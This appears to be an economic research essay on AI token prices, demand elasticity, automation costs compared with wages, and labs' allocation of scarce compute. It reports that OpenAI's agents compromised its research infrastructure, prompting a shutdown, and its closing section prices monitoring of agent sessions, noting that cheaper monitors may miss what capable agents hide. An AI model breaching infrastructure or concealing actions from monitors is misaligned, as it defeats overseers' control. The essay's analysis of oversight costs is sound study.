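In August and September 2026, businesses on Ramp bought more tokens, but their spending stayed flat. Kharazian told Phillips that this had never happened before in Ramp's data. Kharazian reports that in October businesses spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens and 0.5% more on Anthropic's than in September, while the average price fell by 21% in about a month.

Tokens became 21% cheaper and businesses bought about 28% more of them, so they spent about the same. That would imply an elasticity of almost exactly one if nothing else had changed, but AI use was growing anyway. The table shows the elasticity that would explain October's figures at different rates of underlying growth, meaning growth that would have happened without a price change.

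| Underlying growth in one month | Implied elasticity |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.6 |
| 21% (tenfold a year) | 0.2 |

Underlying growth was probably above zero, which would put the elasticity below one. But part of the fall in the average price may have come from buyers switching to cheaper models, which needn't change how many tokens they use. If so, the calculation understates how strongly buyers respond to a price cut.

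Company budgets could also explain the flat spending. A department with $50,000 a month for AI will spend the full amount whatever tokens cost. If prices fall by a fifth, it gets a quarter more tokens. Its elasticity is exactly one, however much AI its staff want to use. If prices doubled, it would have to halve its use, switch to cheaper models or ask for more money.

A third possibility is that staff have no time to use more AI. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use follows the working week. Sundays accounted for 9.8% of weekly use in late 2025 but only 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as their share of ordinary card payments. He concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. An engineer who already has as many agents running as she can check won't start more if the price of tokens falls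 by a fifth, and she might not stop any if it rises by a fifth. Agents that worked without supervision wouldn't face this limit, so demand for them would probably depend much more on price.

### What companies did when their bills rose

Average token prices fell for most of 2026, but many companies' bills rose because their staff used more AI. Their reactions give some idea of what they would do if higher prices raised their bills.

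Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code in four months and then capped its employees' use, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said it was hard to link the rising spending to anything customers valued. The cap is $1,500 a month for each tool an employee uses. If prices doubled, someone who had been spending $700 a month could keep the same level of use for $1,400, but someone already at the cap would have to halve theirs. A price rise would thus force the heaviest users to cut back first, even if Uber never changed its policy.

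Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by how many tokens they used, after employees ran pointless tasks to climb the rankings. If a price rise eliminates this kind of use, the token count falls but the deployment of AI doesn't slow.

Budgets have since become normal. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke with more than 50 corporate customers in *TokenBudgeting* and found that most now set spending limits, starting at $250, but don't agree on the right amount. They think the stories about Uber and Meta are overstated, because those companies had encouraged wasteful use in ways the others hadn't.

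There is also evidence that companies tolerate higher costs. In April, when Anthropic was pushing its business customers from fixed fees towards usage-based pricing, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) found that neither demand nor revenue had slowed. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI had saved them much less than expected, yet most planned to spend more.

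The effect of higher prices on AI use depends mostly on how a small number of companies react. In October, companies in the top 1% by AI spending spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month, according to Kharazian. The median was $801 in the top 10% and $16.32 across all companies. If prices doubled, the median company would pay about $16 more per employee per month, which probably wouldn't change anyone's habits. A typical company in the top 1% would pay over $10,000 more per employee per month unless it cut back.

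These heavy users' spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, which Ramp attributes partly to engineers' summer holidays and partly to falling prices and cheaper models. By October, their spending had risen well above its July level.

### Trading down

When prices rise, a company can try a cheaper model before it stops using AI for a task. Ramp says some businesses have made cheaper models the default for all their staff because these models still perform very well. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45% last summer, but that was still higher than at the start of July.

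Businesses were also slow to adopt the most expensive new model, Fable 5, which cost roughly twice as much per token as Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in the model's first month, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. The businesses in Ramp's data are more technical than average, so others probably used Fable 5 even less. Anthropic's customers could easily do without it because they still had the cheaper Opus.

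Companies that spent their earlier savings on better models can also absorb a price rise by switching back to weaker ones. The German blog *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes figures on this upgrading from the journal version of Demirer and colleagues' study. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 on the study's intelligence index in January 2025, and from one scoring 0.44 by the end of the year.

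Companies that switch to cheaper models would probably stay with the same developer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost exactly as many tokens as the new model gained, while GPT-4o and Gemini were barely affected. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that economists at a workshop came to the same conclusion about new models in general. In the discount test, too, OpenAI's other models lost about four times as much share to Luna and Terra as they would have if the two had taken share from all models in proportion to each model's share.

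Large customers can switch to cheaper models most easily. At Vercel, most apps that handle more than a million requests use at least 11 models, so they can send a job to another model by changing a setting. Smaller companies often use only one. On Microsoft's cloud service, more than half of the companies used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work. These companies have to test a cheaper model before they can rely on it.

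Buyers could save a lot by moving work to cheaper models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses invented prices that are typical of the market in September 2026. A million input tokens cost $5 with a frontier model, $2 with a mid-range one and 20 cents with a small one, and output prices differ by the same ratios. For most requests, the models differ much less in quality than in price. Suppose a company uses the frontier model for everything and all these prices double. It can return its bill to the old level by moving 52% of its work to the small model, or 83% to the mid-range one, provided the weaker models don't need more tokens or attempts.

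Most businesses could save less this way, because they already use cheaper models for more than half of their tokens. In Ramp's data, a frontier token costs about two and a half times as much as the average token from other models. If all prices doubled and these businesses stopped using frontier models, they would still pay about 19% more than before for the same number of tokens. To offset the doubling, they would need to move a lot of work to the cheapest models, such as Luna.

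### What a doubled price would do

The table shows how much total AI use would fall if every price doubled and stayed there. The estimates for single hosts imply an elasticity of roughly 0.3 for the whole market if about three quarters of the sales a host loses go to rivals. The other two elasticities are Lisk's estimate and that of Demirer and colleagues, which would apply to the whole market only if hardly any buyers switched sellers. The last two columns show how long ordinary growth would take to make up the loss. AI use would stay behind the path it would otherwise have followed by that same length of time.

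| Elasticity | Total use | Total spending | Delay if use grows tenfold a year | Delay if use grows threefold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −19% | +62% | 1 month | 2 months |
| 0.8 | −43% | +15% | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1.1 | −53% | −7% | 4 months | 8 months |

In the first few months, the effect would probably fall between the first two rows. Many people would hardly notice the higher price, and those who did could often use a cheaper model. The effect would grow if the price stayed high for a year or more, because companies would set new budgets and developers would cancel features that no longer paid for themselves. Aubakirova and colleagues also expect buyers to become more sensitive to price as models become more alike. That would mostly make buyers quicker to switch models, which would add little to any slowdown in deployment when all prices rise together.

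Doubling chip rents would reduce use by less than the table suggests. If it raised the token price by only 50%, use would fall by 11% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 28% at 0.8.

Switching to cheaper models would further reduce the loss of useful work. A company that moves a job from Opus to Luna uses the same number of tokens but far less computing, and for routine work the result is often just as good. Some tasks would need more attempts or more checking. The hardest would fail on the cheaper model, so they would have to stay on the expensive ones or go back to people. Use of frontier models would therefore fall by much more than AI use as a whole, while most routine automation would continue on cheaper models.

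## Would dearer inference keep people cheaper than AI?

When AI becomes more expensive, a company can also give the work back to people. Whether that saves money depends on the automation threshold, the point at which AI and a person cost the same for a given task. AI is cheaper when

(inference cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate < cost of a person doing the task

The cost of a single attempt is inference plus checking. Dividing that cost by the success rate gives the average cost of a usable result, including the failed attempts. If half the attempts succeed, the company pays for two attempts, on average, for each usable result.

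### The threshold for a four-hour task

Take an invented example. A task takes a person four hours at $75 an hour, or $300. An AI agent uses 20 million tokens per attempt at $1 per million, someone spends half an hour checking the result, at a cost of $37.50, and half the attempts succeed. AI then costs ($20 + $37.50) ÷ 0.5 = $115 per usable result. If the token price doubles, it costs $155, still about half as much as the person. The two cost the same at

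break-even price = (success rate × cost of the person − checking cost) ÷ tokens per attempt

which comes to $5.63 per million tokens. Token prices would have to rise about 5.6 times before the person was cheaper.

This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. If the company instead tries AI once and gives the failures to a person, the average cost is $57.50 plus half of $300, or $207.50. The company saves less, but the break-even price is still $5.63, because an attempt pays off whenever it costs less than the average wages it saves.

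The table gives the break-even price per million tokens for other success rates and token counts, with the same wage and checking cost.

| Success rate | 5 million tokens | 20 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $40.50 | $10.13 | $2.03 |
| 50% | $22.50 | $5.63 | $1.13 |
| 25% | $7.50 | $1.88 | $0.38 |
| 12.5% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If tokens cost $1 per million, doubling the price would make the person cheaper in only two of these cases: 100 million tokens with a 50% success rate, and 20 million tokens with a 25% success rate. With 100 million tokens and an 80% success rate, AI would remain only slightly cheaper. At a 12.5% success rate, the cost of checking alone uses up everything AI could save, so the company wouldn't gain even if tokens were free.

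A price of $1 per million tokens is realistic for work with a lot of cached text. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports about $1.14 for a tool that searches and summarises patients' records. But prices vary widely between models. Suppose that, as in the earlier agent session, 95% of the 20 million tokens are cached input, 4% are new input and 1% are output. At the October prices listed in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), and leaving out any fee for storing the cache, an attempt costs $37 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model at the time, $11 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 30 cents with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. If each model succeeded half the time, the price would have to rise 3-fold for Astra, 10-fold for Opus and almost 380-fold for Flash before the person was cheaper. Flash would probably succeed less often, but its price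 could still rise a lot before it cost more than the person. Without caching, an attempt with Astra would cost $208, and the person would already be cheaper.

### Why longer tasks depend on reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Agent economics*, a forum post with a rough cost model, builds on an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

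Applied to the example, with a time horizon of four hours and with tokens and checking growing in proportion to the length of the task, the costs are:

| Task length | Success rate | AI cost per success | Cost of the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 50% | $115 | $300 |
| 8 hours | 25% | $460 | $600 |
| 12 hours | 12.5% | $1,380 | $900 |

A person becomes cheaper than the AI once the task takes more than about 9.5 hours. Doubling the token price lowers that threshold to 7.8 hours, while doubling the AI's time horizon raises it to 19. This matches the post's conclusion that reliability over long tasks is the only parameter that matters much.

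A company can avoid the steep rise in cost by splitting the work. If someone can check the 12-hour task in three four-hour parts, AI costs $345 instead of $1,380. A follow-up post, *On economics of A(S)I agents*, also models a more gradual fall in success. It argues that human checking costs more than computing for complex tasks, and almost twice as much in the example.

### The case that token use will outrun falling prices

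Rising costs could slow AI deployment even without higher token prices if each task uses more and more tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that among coding agents on OpenRouter, the average request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. *State of AI* reports that the average for all requests had taken two years to rise from under 2,000 to over 5,400.

Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 3.5% in March 2025 to 50.6% a year later, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026). A single agentic task takes many requests. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that an agentic coding task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a reasoning question that the model answers in one go. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the first runs on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software jobs, averaged 27.2 million tokens. It also cites a Gartner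 forecast that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028.

If an attempt at the four-hour task needed 100 million tokens instead of 20 million, AI would cost $275 per success at the old token price. A 13% rise in that price would then be enough to make the person cheaper. So if token use grows, an ordinary shortage could raise prices enough to make people cheaper than AI.

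But the jump from 41,000 to 118,000 tokens overstates the rise in costs. At the average prices Ramp measured in March and October, the cost of an average-sized request would have risen from about 4.7 cents to 7.4, a 58% increase for almost three times the tokens. This estimate is rough because Ramp's businesses aren't the same buyers as OpenRouter's.

Much of what an agent reads is also cached. With Opus 5.5, the additional 77,000 tokens would cost 1.5 cents if they were all cached and 31 cents if they were all new. *TraceLab* (2026) found that rereading made up 59.5% of the cost of coding agents' work, even at the discounted rate for cached text. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that agents' share of spending on OpenRouter rose much more slowly than their share of tokens, because of caching and cheaper models.

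Some of these tokens are also unnecessary. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that using more tokens didn't bring higher success rates. *Beyond Code Generation* describes a study in which agents kept revising programs that already passed their tests and repeatedly wrote code that wouldn't compile in less familiar programming languages. A company that stopped such runs early could offset part of a price rise and still finish as much work.

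Newer models sometimes use fewer tokens too. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found in September that GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task at its highest setting, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 to reach the same score. But Astra cost about 60% more to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, because its higher price per token outweighed its lower token use.

Tokens per request also don't measure how much work gets done. If agents use three times as many tokens because they now do jobs that would take a person three times as long, AI has become no more expensive relative to wages.

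### Is an hour of AI work getting more expensive?

In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord compares AI costs per hour of human work. He divides the cost of a task at the model's time horizon by the hours a person would need for it. If a model's time horizon is two hours and the task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. METR's time horizons could keep growing while the work became less and less affordable. Ord compares this to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical.

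His figures come from a METR chart that shows how far each model's time horizon rises as its budget grows. At first the horizon grows faster than the budget, and later it levels off. The point in between, where an hour of work is cheapest, is the model's "sweet spot". At that point, an hour of work cost 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

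The models cost far more per hour on tasks near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He warns that the chart covers few models and that METR's prices for some OpenAI models were estimates, which may be several times too high.

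Jean-Stanislas Denain replied at Epoch AI in February 2026, mainly to another essay in which Ord argued that recent training methods make models more expensive to run. Denain accepts that new capabilities can be expensive at first. But Ord's chart includes only models that were among the best available at release, so it can't show how quickly cheaper models catch up. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost of reaching that score still fell to about a third in eight months.

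Denain estimates very roughly that the cost of doing a given job with AI generally falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. He notes that the decline may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents. It may also look faster on benchmarks than in real work.

At Denain's rates, work that cost $350 an hour would fall to the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. Doubling token prices would add four to five months. Ord's argument therefore supports the idea that high prices could slow deployment for the newest and hardest work, while Denain's rates limit how long that slowdown could last. Some slowdown could still continue, because by then newer models would have new, expensive capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling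 and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest number of tokens a model can use productively grows over time.

A LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, disputes Ord's numbers. On METR's chart, the budget is the most a model may spend on any one task. To raise GPT-5's time horizon to 1.6 hours, the budget has to be large enough for the model to finish some four-hour tasks. Ord in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. The post estimates that his method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

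By the post's measure, successful runs near a model's time horizon cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and this ratio didn't rise as models improved. If inference costs 3% of the wage, checking costs 12.5% and half the attempts succeed, token prices would have to rise to 12.5 times their current level before using AI cost as much as paying a person. The true margin is probably smaller, because successful runs tend to cost less than failed ones. Including failures raised the measured cost of some of OpenAI's reasoning models, but the ratio still didn't trend upward.

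The post also reports how models perform when a company caps spending at a set fraction of the human cost. The length of the tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of that cost. Lowering the cap from a quarter to a thirty-second has the same effect as an eightfold price rise with the cap held at a quarter. This only modestly reduced the length of the tasks that Claude 4 Opus could complete.

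This is the best evidence against the idea that price limits what agents can profitably do. It covers software and similar tasks that a computer can mostly grade automatically, so we can infer little from it about work that takes a person a long time to check. Still, Ord's claim that hourly costs are rising looks weak. He may still be right that the best result a model can produce costs far more than a typical one.

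### What AI costs compared with wages

A few years ago, cost ruled out a lot of automation. Svanberg and colleagues estimated in 2024 that only 23% of the wages American businesses paid for tasks computer vision could do went to tasks that were worth the cost of automating. A business had to pay for a system tailored to its task, and a small firm couldn't spread that cost over enough work. General-purpose models have since replaced much of that upfront cost with a charge per token. Many companies can now try AI on a task for a few dollars.

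The table compares several costs from 2026 with the example's wage of $75 an hour. The health-record figures are calculated from the median number of tokens per task. The other figures come from *TraceLab*; *NatureBench* (2026), which tests agents on problems from papers in *Nature* journals; and Signal65, an industry analyst that tests models on office jobs.

| Work | AI cost | Paid time for the same money |
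| --- | --- | --- |
| Health-record task | 44 to 72 cents | 21 to 34 seconds |
| Coding session, median | 61 cents | 29 seconds |
| Coding session, average | $9.70 | 8 minutes |
| Coding session, 99th percentile | $178 | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Correct office task, Fable 5.1 | $2.46 | 2 minutes |
| Research problem, GPT-5.5 | $6.01 | 5 minutes |

Apart from the Signal65 figure, these are costs per attempt, and none includes checking. Even so, a person would have to be extremely fast to compete on price for most of the work. The longest coding sessions are an exception. If prices doubled, a $178 session would cost as much as almost five hours of the worker's time, so it would have to replace at least that much work to break even.

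Companies' total AI bills show a similar split. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the 1% of firms that spent most on AI paid $7,449 per employee per month in the spring of 2026, less than half an engineer's typical salary. October's $10,200 would be under 70% of that salary. At $75 an hour, AI would need to save each employee 136 hours a month to cover the $10,200, compared with 13 minutes at the median firm.

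If prices doubled, the heaviest users would need AI to save 272 hours per employee, more than most people work in a month. For them, AI pays off only if it produces work the staff could not have done themselves, or earns money another way, such as by running inside a product the company sells. These firms have the strongest reason to compare the cost of AI with the cost of hiring more people.

AI already costs more than staff in a few cases. Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026) cites an Nvidia executive whose research team costs more in AI than in pay, and an employee at another company who used more than $150,000 worth of tokens in a month. Neither example proves that a person would have been cheaper, because nobody reported how much work the AI did.

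Even companies that track output closely struggle to measure what their AI spending buys. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a vendor's finding that finished code per dollar of AI spending fell by about 70% during 2026. But the case study found that token use was only about 20% higher in weeks when an engineer saved twice as many code changes as usual, so much of the spending evidently goes on other work, such as investigating a bug or testing an idea that the engineer then drops. Dividing the bill by finished code counts all of that work as waste, though some of it is useful, so the 70% fall doesn't necessarily mean that AI coding became more than three times as expensive.

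### Reliability

Many companies don't use AI for some tasks because it can't yet do them well enough. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, in which agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the results. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%.

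If the four-hour task had Fable 5's success rate, AI would cost $364 per success, and the person would already be cheaper. At the other two models' success rates, AI would be more expensive than the person even if tokens were free. The real projects have different wages and checking costs, but the example shows that a price cut would do little to make AI competitive on them. A company that can tell in advance which projects AI will complete successfully could still profit from automating those.

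*Our latest work* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in November Epoch AI tried six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Even a very reliable model can create a lot of work for the people who depend on it. Signal65 found that the best model it had tested completed 98.6% of single jobs but only about 90% of five-step workflows for IT staff, since a mistake at any step can spoil the result. With a 98.6% success rate, a company that runs 10,000 single jobs a month would have to find about 140 failures.

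### Liability and integration

An undetected mistake can cost far more than the tokens. In the four-hour example, suppose 1% of the results that pass the check contain an error that a person wouldn't have made, and each of these errors costs the company $20,000 in compensation and repairs. This raises the average cost of a result by $200, to $315, which makes the person cheaper. The token price would have to rise more than fivefold to have the same effect. Where errors can injure people or lead to lawsuits, companies therefore have reason to wait for better models or better checks, whatever happens to token prices.

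Integration, the work of connecting AI to a company's data and software, is an upfront cost. If it costs $50,000 and the company does the task 10,000 times, it adds $5 each time. If the company does the task only 100 times, it adds $500, which is more than the person's whole wage for the task. Svanberg and colleagues found the same problem with computer vision, and general-purpose models have reduced it but not removed it.

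People may not use a tool much even after their company installs it. The health-record tool cost well under a dollar per task, yet the fifth of users who did the most tasks per day used it on a median of only seven days, and the rest on a median of three. Some users probably didn't need it more often, but token prices can hardly explain why people used it so little.

### Management and supervision

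According to Ramp, companies have no proven, standard way to measure the return on AI spending, and the biggest spenders see their AI costs jump by 50% or more in about one month out of four. A manager who can't tell what the money bought may cut the budget after such a jump, even if AI is still far cheaper than staff. A price rise can therefore reduce AI use well before AI reaches the automation threshold. But Ramp also notes that many companies keep spending for fear of falling behind.

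More than half of the American businesses that Ramp Economics Lab (2026) tracks were paying for AI by the autumn of 2026, but Kharazian found that employees still supervise most of the work. Adoption is therefore far more common than full automation. Supervision also makes token prices matter less, because wages are much of the cost. In the four-hour example, tokens account for 35% of the cost of an attempt, so doubling their price raises the cost of a result by 35%.

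If agents become reliable enough to work mostly alone, tokens will account for more of the cost. If checking the four-hour task takes only $5 worth of someone's time and 95% of attempts succeed, AI costs $26 per result. Doubling the token price raises that by 80%, to $47, but the token price would have to rise 14-fold before the person was cheaper.

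## Which uses of AI would a high price slow, and which would it spare?

During a chip shortage, nearly every working chip stays busy, so a higher price mostly changes which jobs the chips do. Buyers first drop the jobs worth least to them, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Suppose a charity would pay up to $3 for a translation that costs $2 in tokens, and a hacker expects to make $30 from an attack that also costs $2 in tokens and does $100 of damage to other people. If token prices double, each job costs $4. The charity gives up its translation, but the hacker still profits from the attack because the token price covers chips and electricity, not the damage.

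### Value to the buyer and harm to others

| | Little harm to others | Serious potential harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer would pay a lot | Fixing bugs in a company's payroll software | Research on more capable AI |
| Buyer would pay little | Chatting with a fictional character | Mass-produced scam messages |

A price rise removes uses in the bottom row first. Some of these uses are large. *State of AI* found that creative roleplay was unexpectedly popular on OpenRouter. If high prices drove those users away, token counts would fall but safety would barely improve.

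Even a large price rise might not stop AI-written scam messages, because each one costs very little to write, though it also brings in little on average. In a hypothetical campaign, a scammer uses GPT-6 Luna to write a million personal messages, each with 800 tokens of input and 200 of output. At Luna's list price, that costs $180. If one recipient in 100,000 loses $500, the scammer takes in $5,000. If the scammer had no other costs, Luna's price would have to rise almost 28-fold before the campaign lost money.

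Other harmful uses need few tokens in total. Someone who wants help making a poison may need only one long conversation, which costs a few dollars at most. The price won't stop that person, though the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring may.

Price matters more when an attack takes many attempts. If an agent finds a usable weakness in a bank's software once in several thousand runs, an attacker with a fixed budget finds half as many weaknesses after prices double. But the bank pays the same prices to search its own software for weaknesses.

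### AI research inside the laboratories

Research on more capable AI belongs among the high-risk uses because it determines how soon new capabilities arrive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company doesn't yet know how to safely reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

The laboratories' own use of AI grew sharply while chip rents were rising. Tunguz reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $14 of inference a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 by mid-August. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the figure at $2,400 a day at list prices, about 170 times the March level. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

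At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI itself pays less, because it pays only for the computing. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin on GPT models is about 50%, which would put the cost of serving the median researcher at about $1,200 a day.

The real cost of internal research also depends on what else the chips could do. If OpenAI has already rented chips that would otherwise be idle, using them for research costs almost nothing extra. If customers are waiting, OpenAI can't sell them the tokens its researchers use, so the researcher's $2,400 of tokens costs it up to $2,400 in lost sales. A shortage therefore makes internal research more expensive even if the company's chip contracts don't change.

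OpenAI gets a lot of work for this money. It estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, from ratings by the company's models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

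These companies have strong reasons to keep paying. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic makes AI-driven self-improvement the core of its business plan in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. An ordinary company can put off an agent project for a year if it isn't worth the money, but a laboratory that put off its research would expect a competitor to overtake it. The laboratory's demand for research computing is therefore probably much less sensitive to price than its customers' demand for tokens.

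### How a laboratory divides scarce chips

An AI laboratory can use its chips to serve customers, train its next model, or run the smaller experiments and internal agents that help researchers improve that model. In theory, the company does best when one more chip-hour would be worth the same in all three uses. The value of serving customers is fairly easy to measure because they pay straight away, but the company has to guess how much future revenue an experiment will bring. How it divides its chips therefore depends heavily on what its executives believe about the future.

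Suppose a laboratory expects 100,000 chips, with 60,000 for customers and 40,000 for research and training, but its supplier delivers 10,000 fewer. If the laboratory takes the whole shortfall from the customers' share, it sells about 17% fewer tokens and research continues as planned. If it cuts research and training instead, they lose a quarter of their computing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt that gives an idea of how much this would slow progress:

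software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing available for research and development. With a quarter less computing and the same labour, progress slows by 12%. With half the computing, it slows by 27%, and the laboratory would need 76% more labour to compensate. AI agents increasingly supply that labour, and they also need chips.

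Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing went into developing 36 training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't slow such inventions dramatically. But his list contains only ideas that worked, and a laboratory also has to pay to test the ones that don't. Among the inventions that took significant resources, the computing needed doubled every year, so a shortage of computing may slow progress more now than it would have in the past.

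A laboratory also can't keep taking chips away from its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, writes that Anthropic has committed itself to years of computing bills, while its customers can leave at any time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion, so the expense was equal to about 55% of revenue. Investors can cover a gap for some time, since Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz. But its computing commitments come to roughly $800 billion, which it can't meet without a lot of customers.

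Timing makes the conflict less severe. Customers who ask a question want the answer right away, but many experiments can wait until the evening or the weekend. Business use drops sharply on Sundays, which probably leaves chips free for research. Anthropic moved some of its customers' work into the same quiet periods by cutting quotas at peak hours and encouraging use at other times.

### Did customers or researchers give way in 2026?

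A shortage could slow research along with everything else, or laboratories could protect research and make customers wait. If they protect it, AI spreads more slowly but new capabilities keep arriving at the same pace.

OpenAI and Anthropic limited customers' use in the spring. In the autumn, most companies using Claude still told Futurum that limits of some kind had slowed or blocked their work.

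Meanwhile, research sped up. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. By then, its researchers' agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) describes an outside assessment that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

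That assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Tadepalli. He puts AI's share below half, because he thinks Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power. If he's right, research got many more chips in the same year that customers ran into limits. But he infers this partly from Anthropic's incentives, and the company hasn't published how it divided its chips over the year.

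Customers didn't get less in absolute terms either. Anthropic's sales, measured at constant prices, grew by about half between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI says its available computing has grown significantly since 2025. Both companies had enough new chips to expand research and sales, though research and sales might have grown faster without the shortage. The evidence suggests that the companies gave research priority, since only customers visibly had to wait, but it doesn't show how much research the shortage prevented.

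OpenAI did cut back some of its research that summer, for reasons unrelated to price. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted work on its new Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities.

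In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other work ready for the chips they could no longer use for Astra.

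The same could happen if high prices drove customers away. A laboratory with long contracts has to pay for its chips whether or not anyone buys tokens, so it could move some of those chips to research. That would speed up model development, at least until lost revenue forced the laboratory to rent fewer chips.

### What oversight costs

People who test and monitor AI systems need inference too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives one of the few public figures for how much computing a laboratory uses for safety. Between 13 and 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development, while AI-led research used about 12%. One week is weak evidence about a whole year, and the 6% figure doesn't separate evaluations from other safety research.

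Routine monitoring can be cheap if a weaker model does it. Take the earlier agent session of a million tokens, which costs 55 cents with Claude Opus 5.5. Since 95% of those tokens are cached history, a monitor that reads everything once has to process only about 50,000. Leaving out its short verdict, this adds:

| Monitor | Cost per session | Added to the agent's cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 cents | 36% |
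| GPT-6 Luna | 0.5 cents | 1% |

If all prices doubled, the percentages would stay the same, but a company with a fixed monitoring budget would have to check half as many sessions or switch to a cheaper monitor. A cheaper monitor would probably miss more of what a capable agent was trying to hide.

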